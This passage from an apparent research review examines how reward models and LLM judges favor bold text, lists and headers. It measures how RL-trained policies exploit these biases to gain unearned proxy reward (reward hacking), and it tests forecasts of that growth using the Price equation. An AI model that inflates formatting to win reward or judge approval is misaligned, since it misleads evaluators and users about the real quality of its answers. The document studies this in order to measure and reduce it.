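| Qwen | Llama | 218 to 847 | At most 4% |
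| Llama | Llama | 218 to 553 | At most 4% |

The Qwen policy's result changed greatly with the reward model, which suggests that the policy's own tendencies were not enough to make formatting a major source of rent. Under the Llama reward model, lists of outside resources accounted for about 5% of the rent in both policies, slightly more than formatting.

These percentages measure rent, not formatting density. Whatever headers add to both the proxy and gold rewards cancels out, so markdown could have increased a lot despite the low figures under the Llama reward model. The percentages also depend on how much rent comes from other sources. Under the Qwen reward model, rent made up 61% of the Llama policy's proxy gain and 41% of the Qwen policy's, so the same absolute amount of formatting rent could be a smaller share of the Llama policy's total rent.

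The two reward models also had training sets of different sizes. The Qwen reward model was more accurate at equal data, so the researchers cut its training set to 3,000 pairs to match the accuracy of a Llama reward model trained on 20,000. In their tests without reinforcement learning, the unbacked share of the proxy gain (the rent) fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000. Some of the Qwen reward model's bias toward formatting might therefore come from its small training set. A reinforcement learning run with a Qwen reward model trained on 20,000 pairs would test this, but the two reward models would no longer be matched in accuracy.

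### Longer answers can hide the growth

Answers grew longer in all four combinations, so a policy could add formatting elements to every answer while its formatting density stayed flat or fell. In the runs with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, mean length rose by a factor of 1.9, so the number of elements per answer would have to nearly double to keep the same density. With the Llama reward model, the Qwen policy's answers grew by a factor of 3.9, and the number of elements would have to nearly quadruple.

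Length growth and formatting rent did not rise together across the table. The Qwen policy trained with a Llama reward model wrote the longest answers, but formatting accounted for almost none of its rent. Length therefore can't replace formatting as a measure of what a policy has learned. The longest answers averaged 847 tokens, which suggests that the 1,024-token limit cut many of them short.

The effects of length and formatting are difficult to separate within one combination. Wang, Du and colleagues compared the three seeds' answers to the same prompt at the same step, which differed in length, to estimate how rent changed with length. They then multiplied that estimate by the growth in length over the run. For the Qwen policy under the Qwen reward model, this linked 22% of excess rent to length. The method is correlational, and longer answers often have more bullets, so adding this 22%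 to formatting's 35% would count some rent twice.

### Selecting answers without training the policy

Best-of-$n$ selection applies a reward model's preferences without changing the policy, by sampling $n$ answers to a prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Wang, Du and colleagues sampled 256 answers per prompt from each SFT policy, using 1,000 prompts, and found no formatting rent in the selected answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning trains the policy to exploit formatting, whereas selection can only choose among answers the SFT policy already generates.

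The contrast is real, but the two methods apply very different amounts of pressure. The KL divergence between best-of-n answers and the original policy can't exceed

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 256 answers this is about 4.5 nats, the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms. By the end of reinforcement learning, the Qwen policies had drifted by 112 and 119 nats, depending on the reward model, and the Llama policies by 179 and 261. In a pilot run, the policy passed 4 nats before its first scheduled evaluation.

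Best-of-n selection therefore resembles the beginning of a reinforcement learning run more than its end. At step 100, formatting's share of rent was negative under reinforcement learning too. Formatting rent may be missing under selection because selection can't produce it, or because it appears only after much more drift than selection can reach. To tell which, researchers would need to measure formatting's share under reinforcement learning at the same drift, 4 nats.

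In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, selecting answers with a reward model increased formatting. They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-it and selected among them using a reward model that favored both bold and lists. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. With 256 candidates, even selection by a reward model trained without formatted answers raised the share with bold text on AlpacaEval from 53.6% to 60.5%.

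The two findings, one about prevalence and the other about formatting rent, are compatible. A reward model can select more bulleted answers without creating formatting rent if the gold models score those bullets as highly as it does. The studies also used different policies and reward models. When a model already formats about half its answers, as Llama-3-8B-it does, selecting among its existing answers can produce some growth in prevalence without any learning.

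## How strongly do reward models and judges prefer formatted answers?

Most reward models and AI judges that researchers have tested favor bold text over the same words without it. They favor lists less consistently, and they differ on emoji. Human voters also tend to favor formatted answers, but much of that preference disappears once analysts control for answer length.

A formatted answer can win a comparison because of its markup or because its content is better. Researchers separate the two with a deletion test, in which they remove one kind of markup from a formatted answer, keep the words, and have a judge or reward model compare the two versions. An evaluator indifferent to the markup should pick each version about half the time or call a tie.

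Zhang and colleagues ran this test on seven evaluators, with 200 pairs for each kind of markup. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Seven open chat models wrote the answers. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the formatted version, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Evaluator | Type | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
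|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat model used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | Model that writes a verdict | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model | Model that compares two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model with separate scores for several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX, retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
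| Zephyr | Reward implied by a DPO-trained model | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

With 200 pairs, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emoji are compatible with no preference, but its 98% for bold shows a clear preference. Six of the seven evaluators clearly favored bold, while three clearly favored the version without emoji.

Two of the list figures are uncertain. A more detailed table in the same paper gives Zephyr 82% for lists instead of 50%. It also splits GPT-4 Turbo's list verdicts into 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which comes to 71% if each tie counts as half a win, not 75.75%. GPT-4 Turbo favored lists on either figure.

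A win rate doesn't measure how strongly a judge prefers an answer. A reward model scores each answer to many decimal places, so it almost never produces a tie, and a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as a full win. ArmoRM favored bold very consistently, but its 98% win rate doesn't mean that bold added more to an answer's score than it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

FsfairX favors answers without emoji, probably because of its training data. In the 700,000 preference pairs it was trained on, emoji appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones. Bold and lists were each about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones. The reward model favored both, but despite the similar imbalance in the data, it favored bold in 95.5% of pairs and lists in only 68.5%.

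### Newer judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared markdown answers with plain prose versions of the same content, using 50 pairs and showing each pair in both orders. He reports a bias score $b$, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Because the shares of wins, ties and losses add up to one, this converts exactly to the win rate used above:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1 + b}{2}$$

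Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score of 0.76 is equivalent to preferring markdown in 88% of pairs. The equivalent rates are 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 70% for Llama 3.3 70B and 55% for GPT-4o. With so few pairs, GPT-4o's rate has a standard error of up to 7 points and is consistent with no preference. The other four models clearly favored markdown, and the three with the highest rates did so about as consistently as GPT-4 Turbo favored bold.

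All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these results may not hold for the models that labs use as judges now. The comparison also replaces all markup with prose, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of markup and kept the rest of the layout. GPT-4o's result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models lost a preference that GPT-4 Turbo had.

### When formatting competes with quality

A deletion test keeps the words the same, so it can't show whether formatting outweighs a real difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting seems to have outweighed quality for GPT-4. In one, the prompt asked how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Both answers reached the right result, and GPT-4 first preferred the one with more careful notation. After the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4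 switched to it.

The second example, about the last word anyone will speak at the end of the world, is a weaker test of formatting because the reformatted answer also lost a sentence. Two chosen examples can show that reversals happen but not how often.

Benchmarks test for such reversals on a larger scale. RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, includes pairs in which style, such as length and markdown, conflicts with substance. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the hard part of RM-Bench and adds a test built from Chatbot Arena votes. This test includes only votes for the shorter answer, in pairs where the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that always favored the longer, more formatted answer would get every pair in this test wrong.

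The test also confirms that people sometimes choose the plainer answer, but it can't show how often, because its makers discarded votes for the more formatted one. In every pair, the more formatted answer is also the longer one, so a reward model that favors only length would fail as badly as one that favors bullets.

### How little data creates a preference

Zhang and colleagues measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor formatting. They started from 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback answers and removed the pairs that contained the markup under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred to the same answer without the formatting, and trained a reward model on each mixture.

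| Added pairs, relative to the filtered data | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Even relative to the unfiltered set, 0.70% is only about 500 pairs. Most of the effect on lists came with the first 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, and the later gains of two to four points are within sampling error. The effect on bold required more data and grew by 22 points as the share of pairs rose from 0.35% to 0.70%.

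The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why so few pairs are enough. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, so training can lower the loss by adjusting the score for accuracy, tone, length or other differences. The two answers in an added pair have the same words, so the model can only score one above the other by rewarding the markup. The filtered data also contained no formatted answers that lost, so no pair trained the model to score formatting lower.

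The test is biased toward a large effect because the researchers made its pairs with the same deletion procedure as the added training pairs. A reward model that has learned to recognize copies stripped of formatting might give formatting less weight when it compares two independently written answers.

Reward models can also learn these preferences without planted pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback data without filtering out the formatted answers, it favored bold in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. GPT-4 had rated the answers in that dataset on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In one public version of the dataset, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected ones, and bold in 3.2% and 2.6%. These modest differences were enough to produce a stronger preference for lists than any of the planted mixtures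 did.

### What people vote for

Zhang and colleagues compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes, rather than using human raters in their deletion test. They made the same comparison for GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval.

| Answers containing | People's choices: winners | People's choices: losers | GPT-4's choices: winners | GPT-4's choices: losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
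| Bold | 7.61% | 4.54% | 42.76% | 16.78% |
| Lists | 38.84% | 31.67% | 61.73% | 49.96% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.99% | 1.40% |

Researchers have concluded that people share GPT-4's preference for bold text and lists but not its preference for emoji, but the evidence on emoji is thin. Among nearly 50,000 votes, about 364 winning answers and 309 losing ones contained an emoji, a difference of roughly two standard errors. Emoji were 18% more common in winning answers than in losing ones, and lists were 23% more common. The votes are therefore compatible with either a weak preference for emoji or none.

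Comparing winning and losing answers also can't separate the effect of formatting from everything else that makes an answer win. In the human votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Stronger models may also use more markdown, as with Tülu 3's preference pairs, and this could explain part of the large gap in bold text in AlpacaEval.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran Chatbot Arena, tries to separate these influences by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

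$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength. For each style feature $k$, $z_k$ is a normalized version of $(n_A - n_B)/(n_A + n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the two answers' lengths or their counts of headers, bold spans or list items. Six list items against two therefore gives the same value as 30 against ten. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how much having more of that feature raises an answer's odds of winning.

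In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis on Chatbot Arena with emoji and tone included.

| Feature | 2024, markdown and length | 2024, markdown only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
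| Emoji | not included | not included | −0.004 |

The coefficient for lists is 0.031, so a lead of one normalized unit in lists raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 50.8%. A one-unit lead in each of lists, headers and bold would raise it to 51.8%, and a one-unit lead in length alone would raise it to 56.2%. Leaving length out of the regression makes the coefficient for lists more than three times as large, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

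The estimate that controls for length may be too low. Markup takes up tokens, and a bulleted answer may be easier to read because it is long, so the length coefficient could include some of formatting's effect. The estimate that doesn't control for length is probably too high. LMSYS described the analysis as observational and proposed randomized trials to settle the question.

A small advantage from formatting in each vote can move a model a long way in the rankings if it formats most of its answers. Controlling for markdown alone moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 15th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 8th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, so length doesn't explain most of its rise.

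The 2025 coefficient for emoji would change the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point. Tone mattered more, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. But Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone by reading the whole conversation, including the emoji. If emoji lead it to label an answer "very positive", the regression will count any votes they won as an effect of tone. The result therefore shows little benefit from emoji among answers of the same tone, but emoji may still help by making an answer seem cheerful.

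People outside Chatbot Arena also seem to like formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyzes votes from the company's chat app, where users occasionally compare two replies mid-conversation. Users favored longer answers and richer markdown. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text and ranked low. After Scale controlled for markdown, o3 rose from 9th to 5th, while none of the other 12 models moved more than two places.

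The same analysis found that users favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful work, but also that the regression may miss some other cause. Slower models may write better answers, and the markdown coefficient could reflect a similar unmeasured difference between models.

Soumik's study includes a very small direct test with people. Two annotators compared the markdown and prose versions of 30 pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. He takes this as confirmation that the judges are biased and that markdown doesn't simply make answers easier to read. With only 30 pairs, however, the human figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. The judge at 97% almost certainly favored markdown more than these annotators did,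 but the evidence that the one at 73% did is weak.

### The price of a feature

To find out how much formatting adds to a score, Wang, Zhang and colleagues run the deletion test on a reward model and record the drop in score. They call the average drop the price of the feature:

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\big[z(x,y) - z(x,y^{-k})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the standardized score and $y^{-k}$ is the answer $y$ without feature $k$. The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations, over 18,537 answers that contained list markers as well as headers or bold text. These answers came from six policies already trained with reinforcement learning against the proxy, a small Qwen reward model.

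| What the researchers deleted | Drop in proxy reward | Drop in gold reward | Drop in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 | −0.139 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 | −0.016 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.269 |

One standard deviation of the proxy's score equals 2.161 raw points, so these score differences can be converted to win probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. The fully formatted answer scores 0.485 standard deviations higher than the same answer without formatting, which gives it a 74% chance of winning. For list markers alone, the chance is 51.5%. A reward model can therefore prefer the formatted answer in nearly every pair, but only by a moderate margin.

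Deleting both kinds of markup lowered the proxy reward by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate drops (0.202). The prices don't add up because headers and lists partly substitute for each other. Let $A$ be the value of headers and bold in an answer without list markers, $B$ the value of list markers in an answer without headers or bold, and $H$ the adjustment when an answer has both. The three deletions then give

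$$A + H = 0.174, \qquad B + H = 0.028, \qquad A + B + H = 0.485$$

The solution is $A = 0.457$, $B = 0.311$ and $H = -0.283$. Adding headers and bold raises the score of an unformatted answer by 0.457, but raises the score of an answer that already has list markers by only 0.174. Adding list markers raises the score of an unformatted answer by 0.311, but raises the score of one that already has headers and bold by only 0.028. Either kind of formatting alone therefore gives most of the gain from using both.

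Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that one more element adds less than average to the score of an answer that already has a dozen. The average is only about 0.01 standard deviations per element, from a total effect of 0.174 spread over about 16.5 header or bold elements per answer. But the three deletions measure how headers substitute for lists, so they don't show whether the seventeenth header adds less than the first. Diminishing returns within one kind of markup are plausible, and deleting a single header at a time would test for them directly.

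The deletion procedure may exaggerate the substitution. The researchers kept the line breaks when they removed one kind of markup, but joined the lines of each list into a paragraph when they removed all of it. Some of the 0.485 could therefore be a penalty for dense blocks of text. Deleting both kinds of markup without joining the lines would show how large that penalty is.

The gold reward showed the opposite pattern, falling by 0.313 when the researchers removed only headers and bold, but by 0.216 when they removed all the markup. Bullets without their bold labels apparently scored worse than ordinary paragraphs, possibly because the partly stripped answers looked broken, with section titles left as stray lines. If so, part of the drop comes from damaging an answer written for markdown, and a policy that wrote plain prose from the start would lose less.

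These results suggest that not all formatting is empty decoration. The gold models scored headers and bold higher than the proxy did, so deleting only those increased rent. Only deleting all formatting reduced rent, by 0.269. Whether formatting counts as unearned reward therefore depends on which version of the answer is used for comparison.

How much a reward model's score drops when formatting is deleted also depends on which model wrote the answers. In another part of the study, the researchers retrained copies of the proxy to give higher scores to list markers. In four such copies, the drop from deleting list markers grew by 0.75 to 0.92 on answers from SFT policies, but by only 0.24 to 0.49 on the heavily formatted answers from the trained policies. This fits the substitution between lists and headers, since the trained policies' answers still had plenty of other structure after the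 deletion. Measurements made before training can therefore be out of date by the end of it.

The proxy rewards full formatting surprisingly heavily, given that the gold models chose the winners in its training data. Wang, Du and colleagues had SFT policies write pairs of answers and kept the pairs that the gold reward clearly separated. But when the researchers removed all formatting from answers, the proxy's score fell by more than twice as much as the gold reward. The proxy's small training set may partly explain this. The answers also came from policies that had trained for 600 steps to raise the proxy's score, so they probably contain the kinds of formatting that it overrates most.

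## Can the growth be predicted from a reward model's preferences?

A reward model's preferences can largely predict the growth, at least for one small model over a few hundred training steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed how strongly a reward model favored headers, bold text and lists, and forecast the effect of each change on a policy before training it. Their better forecast explained 82% of the policy's response, while one based on the average drop in score when a feature is deleted explained only 50%.

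### Two ways to make a forecast

The first method starts from prices. If an edit to the reward model makes each header worth more, the policy should write more headers, and also more of whatever tends to accompany headers in its answers. The method multiplies the change in each feature's price by how the features vary together among answers to the same prompt:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\, \Delta p_j$$

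Here $f_k$ is the number of elements of kind $k$ in an answer, $s_k$ is the average of $f_k$ over the policy's answers, and $\Delta p_j$ is the change in reward per element of kind $j$. The coefficient $\kappa$ sets how far the policy moves. The sum includes only features whose reward per element has been estimated.

The second method skips the prices. Researchers score a set of answers with the old and the new reward model, take the difference $\Delta r$ for each answer, and calculate how it varies with the feature:

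$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k, \Delta r)\big]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance among answers to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over prompts.

This formula follows from a simplified model of one training step, the exponential-weights update. The update multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage $A$, the amount by which its reward beats that of other answers to the same prompt:

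$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\, \frac{e^{\eta A(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\eta A}]}$$

For a small step size $\eta$, $e^{\eta A}$ is close to $1 + \eta A$, and the fraction is close to $1 + \eta(A - \mathbb{E}_t[A])$. The average of a feature $f$ after the step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f] \approx \mathbb{E}_t[f] + \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_t[fA] - \mathbb{E}_t[f]\,\mathbb{E}_t[A]\big) = \mathbb{E}_t[f] + \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(f, A)$$

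Subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change its covariance with $f$, so the reward $r$ can replace $A$. One step with the old reward model changes the feature by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_{\text{old}})$, and one step with the new reward model changes it by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_{\text{new}})$, a difference of $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$.

If the covariance stays roughly constant, these differences add up over the run, and $\kappa$ is about $\eta$ times the number of steps. If training instead reaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, $\kappa$ equals $1/\beta$, which is 200 in these runs. The theory doesn't give $\kappa$ between these two cases, so researchers have to fit it to finished runs.

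In this example with invented numbers, a policy writes four answers to one prompt, and a new reward model scores them slightly differently from the old one.

| Answer | Headers | Change in reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | +0.04 | 0.40 |

The reward changes average zero, so the covariance is the average product, 0.38 / 4 = 0.095. With $\kappa$ at 47, the value that Wang, Zhang and colleagues later fitted for headers and bold, the forecast is about 4.5 more headers per answer. Applying the exact exponential factor gives 4.4. The approximation is only good for modest changes. At $\kappa = 200$ it would forecast 19 more headers, which is impossible because reweighting these four answers can't raise the average from 4 to more than 10.

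Now suppose a deletion test finds that the new reward model gives 0.004 more reward per header. The variance of the header counts is 14, so this method forecasts 47 × 14 × 0.004, or about 2.6 more headers. This differs from the covariance forecast because answer D gained more reward than its headers account for. It may also be the most thorough answer, and the new reward model may favor thoroughness. Deleting the headers leaves the thoroughness in place, so the deletion test doesn't measure its effect. The covariance also reflects thoroughness and anything else that tends to occur alongside headers. These affect the header count because training makes the whole answer more likely, including its ten headers.

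### A formula borrowed from biology

The covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits spread under natural selection. (The name has nothing to do with prices.) Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, independently derive it for reinforcement learning of language models. They say that a trait hitchhikes when it spreads because highly rewarded answers happen to have it, although the reward doesn't target it. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer, such as a header count, their version is exact:

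$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s), \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

Here $s$ is the amount of the trait in an answer and $T$ is the policy's average.

In one test, a half-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, which was sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The formula's estimates, added up over training, came within 0.033 of the measured change. In a second test, on 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model, estimated and measured changes per step correlated at 0.98.

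These tests confirm the bookkeeping but aren't forecasts, because $\omega$ depends on the new policy's probabilities and can't be calculated before the update. Soubki and colleagues point out that forecasting a whole run takes further assumptions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make two. They use the reward difference in place of $\omega$, and they assume that a covariance from the start of a run stays valid for the next 200 steps. Either assumption could fail, so the forecast had to be tested by experiment.

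### Reward models with planted prices

The experiment required reward models that differed in known ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained their small Qwen reward model on its original 3,000 preference pairs and about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs set an answer against a copy without one of four features: headers and bold, list markers, a closing summary, or a list of outside resources. The other 600 removed one random sentence, to keep the value of content steady. Every retrained model saw the same pairs, and only the labels differed. If the original reward model scored the full answer $\Delta$ points above the stripped one, the label was the win probability

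$$\sigma(\Delta + \delta)$$

A positive $\delta$ raises the reward for the feature and a negative one lowers it. For headers and bold, and separately for list markers, $\delta$ was either +4 or −4, which changed a tied pair's label from 50% to 98% or 2%. A placebo with $\delta = 0$ on every pair reproduced the original preferences and shows the effect of retraining alone.

The planted changes in preference were much weaker than the labels implied. At full strength, a $\delta$ of 4 would shift the preference for a feature by 1.85 standard deviations. On the starting policies' answers, the preference for headers and bold shifted by 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations, and the preference for list markers by 0.20 to 0.49. This doesn't bias the forecasts, because they use the measured changes.

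Eight edited reward models covered half of the 16 possible combinations of higher and lower rewards for the four features. The researchers took six starting policies, all Qwen3 1.7B models already trained with 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and trained each for 50 more steps against the placebo reward model. They then trained each policy separately under each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first of these runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and calculated both forecasts. They later compared each run with the placebo run from the same starting policy.

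This design tests whether changing the reward model changes formatting as expected. The starting policies already formatted their answers heavily, so the design doesn't test whether the original growth after SFT can be predicted, although the derivation applies to that case too.

### How well the forecasts did

Two of the eight edited reward models made the policies' answers grow uncontrollably. Both rewarded closing summaries more and headers less than before the edits. By step 200, 48% of answers trained with one and 30% with the other hit the 1,024-token limit. The researchers excluded both from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. This helped the predictions based on the reward for each feature more than those based on the covariance. With all eight reward models included, the covariance explained 83% of the response to the edits, and the feature rewards explained 15%.

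For the remaining six, the comparison covers three features: headers and bold, list markers, and answer length. The explained share is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta s - \kappa \hat{s})^2}{\sum (\Delta s)^2}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the forecast before multiplying by $\kappa$. It sets the squared errors of the forecast against the errors from predicting no change at all, which is an easier baseline to beat than the average change.

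The 82% is only partly a forecast, because the researchers fitted one $\kappa$ per feature to the finished runs. They had fixed the pattern of changes in advance, but not the overall scale. This mattered little, since the fitted values were similar, at 47 for headers and bold, 41 for list markers and 49 for length. Using a single $\kappa$ for all three features left the covariance method at 82% and lowered the price method to 45%.

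All three values are between a fifth and a quarter of the 200 that the KL-regularized optimum would imply, so the policies fell well short of fully adjusting to the new reward. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a similarly weak response to a different planted preference. Its reward models favored a particular kind of answer by 0.48 and 0.53 on two datasets, but the effects in the trained policies were only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% as large. The resemblance to the Qwen results is probably a coincidence, because the two ratios measure different things. But both results show that the size of a reward model's preference isn't enough to predict how much the policy will change.

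The reward model's preferences predicted the direction of change as well as the covariance did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted the forecasts that had the same sign for all six starting policies, and both methods got all 20 right by the end of the runs. A developer who only wants to know whether lists will become more or less common could use either method.

The covariance's 82% has a 95% interval of 80% to 88%, and the price method's 50% has one of 46% to 53%. Both intervals come from resampling six policies that share a base model, an SFT run and a reward model and differ only in random seed, so they don't measure how well the forecast would do on another base model or with a different set of edits.

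The table breaks the explained share down by feature.

| Feature | Covariance, steps 20–30 | Prices, steps 20–30 | Covariance, steps 160–200 | Prices, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 89% | 81% | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 57% | 64% | 91% | 66% |
| Answer length | 82% | 43% | 84% | 7% |

Neither method is consistently better at predicting formatting. By the end, prices did better on headers and bold, and the covariance did better on list markers. Most of the overall difference between the two methods comes from length.

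### Why prices fail on length

This method can't directly measure a reward model's preference for length, because researchers can't remove an answer's length and leave the rest unchanged, as they can with markup. It can forecast length only from the features it does measure, on the assumption that answers with more headers, for example, are usually longer.

Suppose the four invented answers above have 100, 200, 300 and 600 tokens. With the same $\kappa$ and a reward increase of 0.004 per header, the forecast based on that increase is about 132 more tokens per answer. The forecast based on the covariance between length and the reward changes is about 223 more.

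In the real runs, predictions based on the reward models' preferences were sometimes wrong even about the direction of change. Answers became longer than the placebo's under all six reward models, but the method predicted shorter answers for the two that had lowered the reward for headers.

One reason is that retraining changed more than the planted preferences. Removing a random sentence lowered an answer's score by up to 0.45 standard deviations more under an edited reward model than under the placebo. When the researchers added this change in the value of content to the preference-based prediction, the share it explained rose from 50% to 73%, which closes most of the gap. Substitution between headers and lists, the other known weakness of this method, seems to matter less. Using the score change from deleting a single element, which allows for diminishing returns, raised the share only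 to 55%.

The scale of the rewards also contributed. RLOO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in these runs, doesn't adjust for the spread of the scores, so a reward model whose scores differ more between answers has a stronger effect on the policy. The edited models' scores had up to 1.56 times the placebo's spread. If a reward model already favors long answers, scaling up all its scores makes answers grow faster even when its preferences haven't changed. The covariance captures this effect on length because it uses the scores themselves. The price method misses it because it doesn't measure how much the reward model favors length.

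A replication with three of the starting policies removed this difference by giving every reward model the same spread at the start. The covariance then explained 66% of the late response, and the price method explained 59%. Growth in length under the three reward models with the widest original spread fell by about half, from 134 to 68 tokens, so there was less growth for the price method to miss. Some of the covariance's 32-point lead in the main experiment is therefore probably due to differences in reward scale. The covariance still had a clear lead in the early window, where it explained 88% and the price method explained 67%.

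### Why prices did well on headers

The results for headers and bold look different when rises and falls are separated. The table gives the average change under each of the six reward models, in standard deviations of the count among answers to the same prompt.

| Price of headers and bold | Price of list markers | Price of summaries | Observed change in headers and bold | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
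|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | −1.45 | −0.54 | −1.13 |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | −1.72 | −0.82 | −1.25 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | +1.02 | +1.24 | +1.07 |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | +0.37 | +0.71 | +0.98 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | +1.26 | +1.33 | +1.09 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | +0.51 | +0.85 | +0.99 |

The price method's 87% is due to the two cuts. The covariance forecast matched the first 30 steps after a cut well, but the fall eventually reached two to three times the predicted size. The price method predicted a larger fall from the start and ended up closer.

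The covariance predicted growth better than the rewards for individual features did. For the four reward models that favored headers more, the feature rewards predicted nearly the same average increase, between 0.98 and 1.09, but the actual averages ranged from 0.37 to 1.26. The covariance predictions were somewhat too high, but they ranked the four increases correctly, and the sum of their squared errors on these averages was less than half as large. Four cases are only suggestive, but the result fits the theory, because the covariance accounts for how changing the reward for one feature also changes the reward for other parts of the answer.

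### Does rewarding headers also produce lists?

Headers and lists tend to appear in the same answers, so rewarding one might also increase the other. The Price equation predicts this spillover in both directions because covariance is symmetric.

In the first 20 to 30 steps, it happened in only one. A higher reward for headers and bold raised the number of list markers by 0.27 standard deviations (0.26 in the replication). A higher reward for list markers lowered the number of headers and bold spans by 0.12 standard deviations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to headers and lists substituting for each other in the reward model's scores, which can outweigh their tendency to occur together.

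In these runs, rewarding one kind of formatting mostly produced that kind. By steps 160 to 200, the direct effects were 1.37 for headers and bold and 1.12 for list markers, while both spillovers had shrunk to within 0.01 of zero.

A higher reward for closing summaries had a longer-lasting side effect. At the end of the runs, it was associated with 0.35 standard deviations fewer headers and bold spans and 0.43 standard deviations fewer list markers. This estimate is less certain than the others because only two of the six reward models gave summaries a higher reward, and both also gave headers a higher reward.

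### Switching to a better reward model

Deliberately setting how much a reward model favors a format makes for a controlled experiment, but developers more often replace the reward model with a stronger one. The researchers tested such replacements using three reward models from their group's earlier work. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. The Llama model was only about as accurate as the one it replaced, because Wang, Du and colleagues had matched the two for accuracy.

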